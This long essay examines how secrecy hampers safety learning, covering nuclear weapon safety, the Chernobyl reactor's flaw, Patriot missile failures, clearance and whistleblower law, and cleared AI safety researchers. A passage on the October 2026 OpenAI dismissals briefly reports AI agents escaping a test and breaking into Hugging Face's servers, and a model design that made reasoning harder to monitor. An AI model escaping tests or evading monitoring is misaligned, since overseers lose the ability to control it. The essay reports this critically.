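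Only a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive at the start of 1990. The Defense Department still routinely transported weapons without it by air, which the Energy Department had stopped doing. On the Trident II submarine missile, up to eight warheads containing the more sensitive explosive sat around a third-stage rocket motor whose propellant could detonate.

Von Hippel notes that the panel's unclassified report only hinted at another problem. American weapons are supposed to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear yield is less than one in a million. New three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that some weapons did not meet this standard. An earlier, shorter report by Kidder indicated that these were nuclear artillery shells. The *Washington Post* had reported in May that the government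 was secretly repairing one type of shell in Europe, so officials had started the repair before the public knew of the fault.

In the 1991 report, Kidder graded the warheads from A to D. An A required the improved electrical isolation, insensitive explosive and a casing that keeps molten plutonium from escaping in a fuel fire. Weapons with none of these got a D. Of the thirty types in the stockpile that he graded, three got an A and twelve, including the W69, got a D. Ten of those twelve had been retired or were due to be.

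The Navy followed one of the panel's recommendations by attaching Trident warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube, so that a loading accident could no longer set off the warheads along with the propellant. By 1995 most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, partly because the older weapons had been retired. But the Navy kept the sensitive explosive in both of its Trident warheads, the W76 and the W88, which remained in service into the 2020s. The fault was public, but officials judged that the added safety did not justify the cost of replacing the explosive.

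The record of the affair was also hard to get. Stevens prepared a version of the history for wide distribution among weapons specialists, but the Energy Department raised its classification to Secret. Younger engineers outside the small group with access would have had trouble learning from it. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and, in November 2022, published what it received.

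### The Soviet reactor

The RBMK was a Soviet power reactor that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, the power tended to rise. The control rods were also flawed, because a length of graphite hung beneath the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water below it. When they pushed the rod back in, the graphite first displaced that water, which briefly raised the power in the lower part of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a power surge if nearly all the rods were withdrawn.

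On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant were bringing a reactor back to power with few control rods left in the core. Power rose sharply in one area and damaged the fuel. *The Accident at the Leningrad Nuclear Plant (1975)* (Yusov, 2024) assigns a key role to the senior control engineer, Mikhail Karrask, and examines whether the investigating commission's findings reached other plants, especially Chernobyl.

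Part of the remedy did reach the operators as new rules, according to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International. They needed the chief engineer's permission to keep the reactor running if the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods remained in the core, and below 15 they had to shut it down. But staff at Chernobyl and other plants understood these limits as a way to keep power evenly distributed. Nobody had told them that with too few rods in the core, the emergency shutdown could itself be dangerous, and people are more likely to bend a rule if they don't know what it protects them from.

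The designers got a clearer warning in 1983, when tests at a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the surge directly. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, the chief designer said that design changes would follow, but made none. The designer also proposed limits on withdrawing the rods, but these never entered the plants' operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the surge mattered would never occur.

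When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button on 26 April 1986, they had the equivalent of about eight rods in the core. That August the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented an official account in Vienna that put most of the blame on the operators, and the IAEA's advisory group based its first report on it, according to a later article in Nuclear Engineering International. In 1992 the group gave more weight to the design and thought that the surge caused by pressing the button may well have been decisive. It also listed poor exchange of safety information, both among plants and between operators and designers, as one of the causes. In *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the plant's present management acknowledges that the reactor's shortcomings had been known for years and that improvements came slowly or not at all.

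The blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least thirteen serious reactor accidents before 1986 and claims that the state kept them secret even from managers and operators. That claim is too sweeping for the RBMK, because the rules changed after Leningrad and the designers wrote to the plants after Ignalina. The designers knew about the flaw and had the authority to correct it but did not treat it as urgent, which could also have happened in an open industry.

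Secrecy probably mattered more at the last step, when the operators received a rule without the reason for it. It also shielded the designers from critics who might have asked what had happened to the promised changes. After the accident, Soviet engineers added fixed absorbers to the cores, used richer fuel, raised the minimum number of rods and made the rods move faster. They did most of this within a few years, so technical difficulty does not explain the earlier delay.

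### The clock error at Dhahran

The US Army designed the Patriot missile to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it for use against ballistic missiles. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the area but did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to an arithmetic error.

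After Patriot's radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where it would appear next and searched only a narrow window around that position. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time. The system's clock counted whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100..., a fraction that never ends. The computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register, so the stored number was too small by about 0.0000000954.

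The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The error after 100 hours works out as follows:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The accounting office calculated that this shifted the search window by 687 metres. After eight hours the shift was only 55 metres, or 20% of the window's width of about 275 metres. The radar lost a target once the shift reached half the width, which took about 20 hours.

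Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 why the slightly slow clock mattered. The prediction depends on the difference between two times, so the errors would nearly have cancelled if both times had been converted the same way. But programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the software, and the computer ended up subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

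The Army had known about the drift for two weeks, since receiving Israeli data on 11 February that showed the 20% shift after eight hours. Programmers finished a correction within days. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not specify how long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

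Almost nothing in this sequence suggests that secrecy slowed the repair. Israel shared its data, the Army accepted the warning, and the programmers worked quickly. The warning reached the people who operated the batteries but didn't tell them how many hours of continuous running were too many. The accounting office attributed the late delivery of the corrected software to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. That decision helps explain why the Israelis noticed the drift first. The clock error was not in dispute, although outside scientists later disputed how many Scuds the Patriot had intercepted during the war.

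### The friendly aircraft of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot made the opposite mistake. On 23 March 2003 a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot damaged a Patriot radar with a missile after the jet's instruments indicated that a hostile radar had locked on.

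The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, studied the system and published a summary of a few pages, *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The board found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. The batteries were also badly connected to other radars, so their crews lacked a wider picture of the sky. The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army trained crews to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine engagements with ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a rare mistake was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control.

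Britain's Ministry of Defence had published a summary of its own inquiry in 2004, which gave more detail about the Tornado. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were very broad because they had to cover many missile models. The aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide.

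The Defense Science Board noted that the identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that testers had also seen the software misclassify aircraft before the war, and that the Army had neither adequately corrected the fault nor prepared crews for it.

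Responsibility for identifying aircraft was spread across several services and many kinds of equipment, and a shared fault can easily go unfunded. That seems a more likely explanation for the delay than secrecy, since the people who could have paid for a repair were allowed to see the exercise results. Secrecy may have helped them postpone the repair, because allied governments and the families of aircrew could not ask about failures they had not heard of. The American summary gives no rate of misidentification, so its readers could not judge how likely another mistake was.

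### Secrecy and organisational learning

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms in American nuclear forces, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan makes the best-known case that secrecy impedes learning. He compares two theories. According to the first, organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. According to the second, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are bound to happen when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to recover.

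Sagan found that the nuclear forces learned less from near misses than the optimistic theory predicts. The causes of an incident were often ambiguous. People who feared blame left things out of their reports or presented a narrow escape as a success. Secrecy kept one unit from hearing what had gone wrong in another and kept outsiders from checking the official version.

Secrecy is only part of this explanation, and it probably does the most damage when combined with fear of blame. An officer can more safely leave something out of a report when few people can contradict it. Secrecy can also weaken review. In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, Quist cites the British navy's choice of a gun-aiming system in 1912 and 1913. Secrecy about the candidates and the selection was a major reason the navy picked the inferior system, which did it serious harm at the Battle of Jutland.

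Defenders of secret programmes can reply that these programmes corrected many of their own errors. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch one without authority by tampering with its circuits, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. In June 1975 Los Alamos and Livermore reported that their earlier analysis might have understated the danger that one exploding weapon would set off others stored nearby, although admitting this could make them look careless. A new study of storage arrangements followed. Secrecy can also keep a correction from an enemy. German physicists in the Second World War mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on graphite for reactors. American scientists had the right figure and withheld it, as Quist relates.

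The strongest evidence in defence of secrecy is that no American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Kidder's 1990 *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* called the nuclear safety record "perfect". But the official list of accidents, summarised by the US Department of Defense (1986), includes the crashes at Palomares and Thule, which both spread plutonium widely.

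The absence of a nuclear explosion in past accidents is weak evidence that the weapons were safe. The United States has acknowledged 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. Suppose that each had the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through all 32 without one is (1 − *p*)³², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.09. At the 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only risks higher than about one in eleven per accident. The Pentagon's 1968 standard was one in a million. Confirming that from experience alone would take about three million accidents without an explosion. The actual evidence is weaker still, because some of the weapons in the early accidents did not have their nuclear cores installed.

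Near misses are more informative. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about four megatons each. Reports that the National Security Archive republished in 2022 show that one bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell, and that a single switch in the "safe" position prevented a detonation. A Sandia engineer later counted about thirty incidents in which the same kind of switch had been operated by accident. An outsider who knew only that no bomb had exploded would have thought the design much safer than someone who also knew about the switches would.

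## What can an expert with a clearance still say in public?

Experts with clearances, like the engineers who knew how close the Goldsboro bomb had come to exploding, can still say a good deal in public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists with long access to weapons secrets, explained in *Scientific American* how cheap decoys could defeat the missile defence that the Johnson administration planned to build. They argued from unclassified physics, and could not cite secret test results or tell readers which official claims those results contradicted.

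Cleared experts may keep quiet because the law forbids them to speak, because they fear for their careers, or because access to classified information has changed what they think. Outsiders can't tell from the silence which reason applies, though each would need a different remedy.

### What the courts have allowed

Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst, was among the last Americans to leave Saigon in 1975. When he joined the agency in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about it without approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the evacuation, without submitting the manuscript for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Snepp had breached a duty of trust and must hand over all his earnings from the book, including about $60,000 in advances he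 had already received. The Court reasoned that unreviewed writing harms the CIA even if it reveals no secrets, partly because foreign partners lose confidence that the agency can keep them. It ruled without hearing oral argument, and three justices dissented.

Five former officials challenged the prepublication review system in 2019. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, they complained that the agencies gave authors no fair notice of what to submit and gave reviewers sweeping discretion to suppress speech. One of them, former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for the Pentagon to clear a book about the interrogation of prisoners. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the Fourth Circuit called the review rules "reasonable" and upheld the dismissal of the suit. In principle, reviewers may delete only classified information from a former official's manuscript,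 and the author can sue over the deletions. For writing about AI, the delay may matter more than the deletions, because the programme may have replaced the model it describes by the time the paper appears.

In the third case, the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Washington State base that serviced Trident submarines, citing his criminal convictions and his failure to disclose some of them. He lost the job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board can check whether the agency followed the required steps but cannot review the merits of a clearance decision (LexPlug, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*). Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the Court decided the case by interpreting a statute, although officials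 have since cited it to support broad presidential power over secrets.

Courts will still hear some constitutional claims from people who believe that an agency withdrew their clearance to punish criticism.

### Reporting a secret fault

Whistleblower laws let cleared people report secret problems to certain officials. None of these laws lets them tell the public anything classified.

Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include serious problems and violations of law but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer who finds that a targeting model falls short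 of its required accuracy probably has an urgent concern, but one who thinks the requirement itself is too low may be told that this is an opinion about policy.

The 1998 whistleblower law did not forbid retaliation. President Obama forbade it by directive in 2012, and Congress wrote protections into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. These protections cover retaliation against a person's clearance, but employees have to seek a remedy inside the executive branch, where a panel of inspectors general can recommend that an agency restore a clearance but cannot order it to.

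Employees of defence contractors have somewhat stronger rights. They may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or company staff who investigate misconduct. If the company retaliates and the Pentagon gives no relief within 210 days, they can sue. But the law excludes work for the intelligence agencies. It also less clearly covers "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside normal procurement law and which the Pentagon often uses for new technology.

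Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies can sometimes go to the press with unclassified information. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The government fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean because an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. By the same logic, employees can sometimes lawfully reveal a danger even when the information is marked as controlled unclassified information, although few would risk their jobs to test this.

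All these channels depend on whoever receives the report. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### Losing access

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the Second World War and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In July 1953 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the government should tell citizens more about nuclear weapons. That December the Commission suspended his clearance. The charges concerned his past Communist associations and his opposition in 1949 to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. After four weeks of hearings, a board of three found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The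 Commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

After he lost his clearance, Oppenheimer remained free to discuss anything unclassified, but he said little in public about nuclear policy. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, saying that the Commission had broken its own rules. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the board had read files that the lawyers could not see. It is hard to tell how far he was punished for his advice, because he had admitted lying to security officers in 1943, and a fair board might also have hesitated to clear him. But the Commission published the transcript, so every other adviser could read that an opinion about a weapon had counted against him.

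In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Citing Oppenheimer, he compares the loss of all clearances to "social death". In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, he recalls that for at least fifteen years after his trial ended in 1973, all but two or three of his former colleagues avoided even being in a room with him. Nearly all of them held clearances and feared that contact with him would put those at risk. Few experts will ever leak on Ellsberg's scale, but he also observed that officials freely ignored classification rules when a leak helped their boss. An insider could therefore reasonably expect punishment to depend on whom a disclosure embarrassed.

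Roy Woodruff kept his clearance but could not correct claims he thought were wrong about a weapon he oversaw. In the early 1980s he ran the weapons programmes at Livermore, including the X-ray laser, which was supposed to destroy missiles with beams powered by a nuclear explosion in space. In December 1983 Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the laser was entering its "engineering phase". Woodruff thought it was still a research project and drafted a correction, but Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, would not let him send it. A year later Teller told senior officials that a single device the size of an executive desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, and Batzel blocked Woodruff's second correction.

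Woodruff resigned from the post in October 1985. The laboratory moved him to a small office that colleagues called Gorky West, after the city to which the Soviet Union had exiled Andrei Sakharov. He filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, and won a new position working on treaty verification. The dispute reached the newspapers in 1987, and the government ended the laser project in 1992 without having produced a weapon. Classification kept outside physicists from reading and answering Teller's letters, but it was Woodruff's employer that stopped him from writing to officials who were cleared to read his reply.

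Two actions in 2025 gave presidents and intelligence chiefs new precedents for revoking security clearances in groups. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the clearances of 49 former intelligence officials. They had signed a letter in October 2020 suggesting that emails attributed to Hunter Biden, the son of Trump's election opponent, might be part of a Russian operation. The CIA's reviewers had approved the letter for publication. The administration accused the signatories of using the prestige of their old jobs to influence an election. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them as a group of politicising or leaking intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency and one of its leading experts on AI.

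In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the government from enforcing the president's revocation of Mark Zaid's clearance. Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, had received no individual review. None of these people is known to have lost access over a finding about a weapon's safety. Still, the 2020 letter is a warning to anyone who writes about military AI, because an author can lose a clearance even when prepublication approval protects against a charge of revealing secrets.

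### How access changes judgement

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to become national security adviser, asked Daniel Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints Ellsberg's account of his reply from his memoir *Secrets*. Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above Top Secret. He would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects without the secret information. After about two weeks he would start to think that everyone without that information was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how often it was wrong.

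By then, Ellsberg said, it would be very hard for Kissinger to learn from anyone without the clearances. He would listen to an outside expert and wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Asking this is so tiring that people with clearances give up and stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they start to think mainly about what they want the outsider to believe.

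This is one man's recollection. Ellsberg published it more than thirty years after the conversation, long after he had become a famous opponent of secrecy. It is more credible because he said he had seen the same thing in himself, but he was describing senior officials who read intelligence every day, and an engineer testing software might react differently.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied Livermore's weapons scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Their politics and religious views varied, and some had doubts when they arrived. Gusterson compares the clearance investigation and the first secret work to an initiation. Newcomers learned from colleagues which questions were worth asking, and nuclear tests gave them confidence that people could control the weapons. They could not discuss much of this at home. In his account, their convictions came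 more from working and spending time with colleagues than from any particular secret. Gusterson had no clearance himself, so he relied on interviews and on what he could observe outside the laboratory.

In both accounts, it is hard to tell whether access changes experts' opinions or whether experts with certain opinions are more likely to seek and keep access. People who strongly oppose nuclear weapons seldom apply to Livermore, and those who come to oppose them may leave. Nobody seems to have compared the same experts' opinions before and after they gained access. There are also clear exceptions, such as Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whose reports on warhead safety gave little support to his own laboratory's case for continued testing.

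### The case for cleared critics

Access can also change an expert's mind for good reasons. Someone who has read the test data on a target-recognition program knows how often it fails, while an outsider can only guess. Woodruff could tell that Teller was exaggerating because he had seen the results, and Sandia's engineers knew about the faulty circuits because they had burned them. On this view, cleared insiders are the only critics with the facts, so clearing more critics makes more sense than distrusting those who have clearances.

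In July 1971, shortly after Ellsberg's leak, Francis Bator, a Harvard economist who had worked in the Johnson White House, heard that the White House might cancel outsiders' clearances. He warned Kissinger that this could do the country great harm, because the government could no longer call in experienced people at a moment's notice. A full new investigation cost about $10,000, and many would refuse to go through it again. The need-to-know rule already limited what they could see. Bator also thought a short list of cleared people would tempt officials to use clearances politically, since it is easier to refuse someone a clearance than to cancel one. Younger experts would suffer most, because they could not telephone someone like Kissinger to complain. *Letter to Francis M. Bator from Henry A. Kissinger* (1971) called these views "timely and welcome", though an aide had drafted the reply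 and described it as "non-substantive".

Bator was defending advisers whom the government could consult in private, not public critics. He mentioned that he was about to testify to a congressional subcommittee on trade and that it would be useful for White House staff to brief him first. A witness would learn more from such a briefing, but officials would decide what it covered.

There is a strong argument that experts with clearances are well placed to find faults in military AI, but they may struggle to persuade the public that a fault exists because they must usually leave out the evidence. An official can then reply that other secret evidence points the other way, and readers have no way to judge who is right.

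### OpenAI's cleared researchers

The same question arose on 28 February 2026, when OpenAI announced a deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI will run its own safety software in the cloud and send cleared engineers to help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI presents the researchers as one of several safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The document does not specify how many will take part, whom they may tell about a problem or what they may publish, but the general rules give a rough idea of what they may say.

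OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. A cleared researcher would presumably see what the classifiers flag and some of the surrounding prompts and answers. To read ordinary traffic, the researcher would need the Pentagon to agree that they need to know it. The consequences would be even harder to see. If an analyst used the model to summarise reports about a building and an aircraft later bombed it, the record of who died would be in another system, perhaps inside a special access program. So the researcher might catch a suspicious request or a strange answer but would struggle to measure how often the model's mistakes hurt people. This agreement doesn't cover work for agencies such as the NSA.

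A researcher who found a problem could report it to the Pentagon officials in charge of the contract, the inspector general, Congress, or cleared colleagues who needed to know. The law on defence contractors would probably protect these reports, though there is doubt about other transaction agreements. But the researcher could not give classified details to outside evaluators or to OpenAI executives and board members, even those responsible for safety, unless they had a clearance and a need to know. The company could therefore have to decide whether to withdraw a model for reasons that most of its leaders were not allowed to hear.

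Publication would be harder. The government would have to approve anything drawn from the classified work, and OpenAI would have to agree. A standard clause in defence contracts also bars companies from releasing even unclassified information about a contract without permission, with some exceptions for basic research. The expert could instead reproduce the fault on the commercial version of the model, using invented data, and publish that. This would work for a general weakness, such as a model that becomes overconfident when reports conflict. But the paper could not reveal that the fault had appeared in military use, which might be the main reason to worry about it.

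A cleared researcher's access would also depend on the employer. If OpenAI dismissed the researcher, the access would end with the job, and the researcher would have no government decision to appeal.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case concerns company confidentiality. Nobody has publicly accused the three of revealing classified information, and no account connects them to the Pentagon work.

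In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator brought in by OpenAI. On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that made its reasoning harder to monitor, and OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted app. The staff reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at another organisation.

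OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI had some reason to worry about security, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

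The researchers replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source for the article, which they say undermined their efforts to keep AI reasoning open to inspection. Korbak says he followed the policies on outside contacts, which the company was still writing during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents with people at other companies. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

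OpenAI's account is hard to assess because the company has not said what information the three mishandled. The three give a more detailed account, but their letter does not mention Signal or the disappearing messages. Careful people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the setting also deletes the record that could have settled the matter. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the House Democrats' letter also cites two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing.

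The effect on colleagues is the same whoever is right. The three wrote that former co-workers had become afraid to speak because nobody knew which contacts with outsiders were still acceptable. The three are not neutral witnesses, but others had complained earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements hindered them. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reprints part of the letter.

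Company secrecy is easier to escape than state secrecy. OpenAI can waive its own confidentiality at any time, and an employee who breaks it risks dismissal, a lawsuit or, in serious cases, prosecution for stealing trade secrets. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their defence a week after losing their jobs, without seeking government review. A researcher dismissed from the classified project could have secrecy obligations to both the company and the government. The researcher could still say publicly that a dispute had occurred, but would probably need official approval to describe the model behaviour that caused it.

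## How well can critics without a clearance judge a secret system?

People who have never held a clearance can publish what they like about a secret system, but they lack the programme's own data. How much this limits them depends on the system. In the 1980s and 1990s, critics used television footage, principles of software engineering and a sample device to challenge three American programmes. Some held clearances from other work, but they based their public arguments on unclassified material.

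### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

On 15 February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the maker of the Patriot missile, that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds it had engaged. Mitchell (2000), in *Placebo Defense*, treats the speech as the high point of the official account. The Army then lowered its reported success rate from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992, according to Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. The 59% was still the official figure when they wrote. The House Committee on Government Operations' summary, *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, ends the sequence at 52%. That number seems to count only destroyed warheads, while the 59% also includes Scuds that a Patriot supposedly knocked off course or left with a weak explosion.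 According to Mitchell, the general responsible for the Army's assessment conceded that "intercept" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had passed in the sky.

The wartime mistakes had fairly innocent causes. A Patriot of that period exploded near its target instead of hitting it and threw out metal pellets, so television viewers saw a flash and assumed a kill. The crew's computer displayed a "probable kill" when the Patriot detonated about where it should, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to work. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and they tended to break up on the way down. Crews fired at least 45% of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. The House Committee on Government Operations thought Bush and his field commander probably did not know their claims were false. Mitchell calls the whole affair strategic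 deception, a charge that fits the Army's conduct after the war better than its statements during it.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the first detailed challenge in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92, using Israeli press reports of damage. Before the Patriots arrived, 13 Scuds had damaged 2,698 apartments and injured 115 people. Afterwards, 11 Scuds damaged 7,778 apartments, injured 168 people and killed at least one. A single Scud landing in a crowded street could change these totals, so the evidence was weak, and Postol admitted that it supported no detailed conclusions. But it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate.

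### What news video could show

Postol's colleague George Lewis had meanwhile replayed news footage in slow motion and noticed that some celebrated interceptions looked like misses. The two collected more than 140 tapes.

An ordinary video camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at 2 kilometres a second moves about 70 metres between frames. The Patriot's pellets were lethal only within 5 to 10 metres, so no tape could prove a hit. Postol and Lewis asked whether a tape could rule out a hit.

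They took the first frame in which a Patriot's explosion appeared and measured the gap between the fireball and the Scud. As a ruler they used the distance the Scud moved from one frame to the next. Call that distance *J* and the gap *N* × *J*. The Patriot had exploded at some unknown moment since the previous frame, and the Scud could have travelled at most *J* in the meantime. So the true miss distance was at least

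(*N* − 1) × *J*

Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was 3 or more, which at 70 metres a frame means a miss of at least 140 metres. When the fireball covered the Scud, they did not estimate the distance and looked for other evidence, such as a flash when the warhead reached the ground.

The best tapes showed 32 Patriot attempts to intercept 17 Scuds. Postol and Lewis scored 24 as clear misses and 8 as overlaps. After adding 12 Scuds with less complete footage, they concluded that the Patriot had failed in 28 of the 29 engagements. They could not score the other one because the Scud may have fallen outside the defended area. The Army claimed 26 successes in about 44 engagements, which leaves only about 18 failures. If Postol and Lewis's count is right, the Army's claim was too high even if the Patriot destroyed every Scud that the cameras missed. Sullivan and colleagues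 discarded every case that lacked either a flash on impact or extensive damage on the ground, and 19 failures still remained.

Many experts rejected the method. The General Accounting Office (GAO) relayed their reasons in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992): the cameras were too slow, the pictures lacked depth, and broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. The GAO looked at some of the tapes but did not review them technically. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, told Congress that a camera that slow would nearly always show a successful Patriot exploding behind its target. He was right, but the gap would be no more than about one frame's travel, and Postol and Lewis required a gap of three.

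It was harder to be sure that the bright object at the front of the debris was the warhead. Sullivan and colleagues checked this using fall times. From 11 kilometres up, a warhead should reach the ground in about 10 seconds and an empty fuel tank in 25 to 50. The objects that Postol and Lewis timed typically took about 12. Critics also suggested that the flashes on impact came from burning fuel. But an intact warhead either explodes when it lands or is a dud, and the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriots engaged.

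These reviewers had begun as a panel of the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists. They checked the method but did not measure the tapes again. One of them, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, still had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead, and thought that settling the question might require secret data. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999) disputed the review in more than forty pages. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon. The video evidence is strong enough to refute the 59% figure, but it cannot show that the Patriot destroyed nothing, because the tapes covered only about two thirds of the engagements.

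### What was in the Army's files

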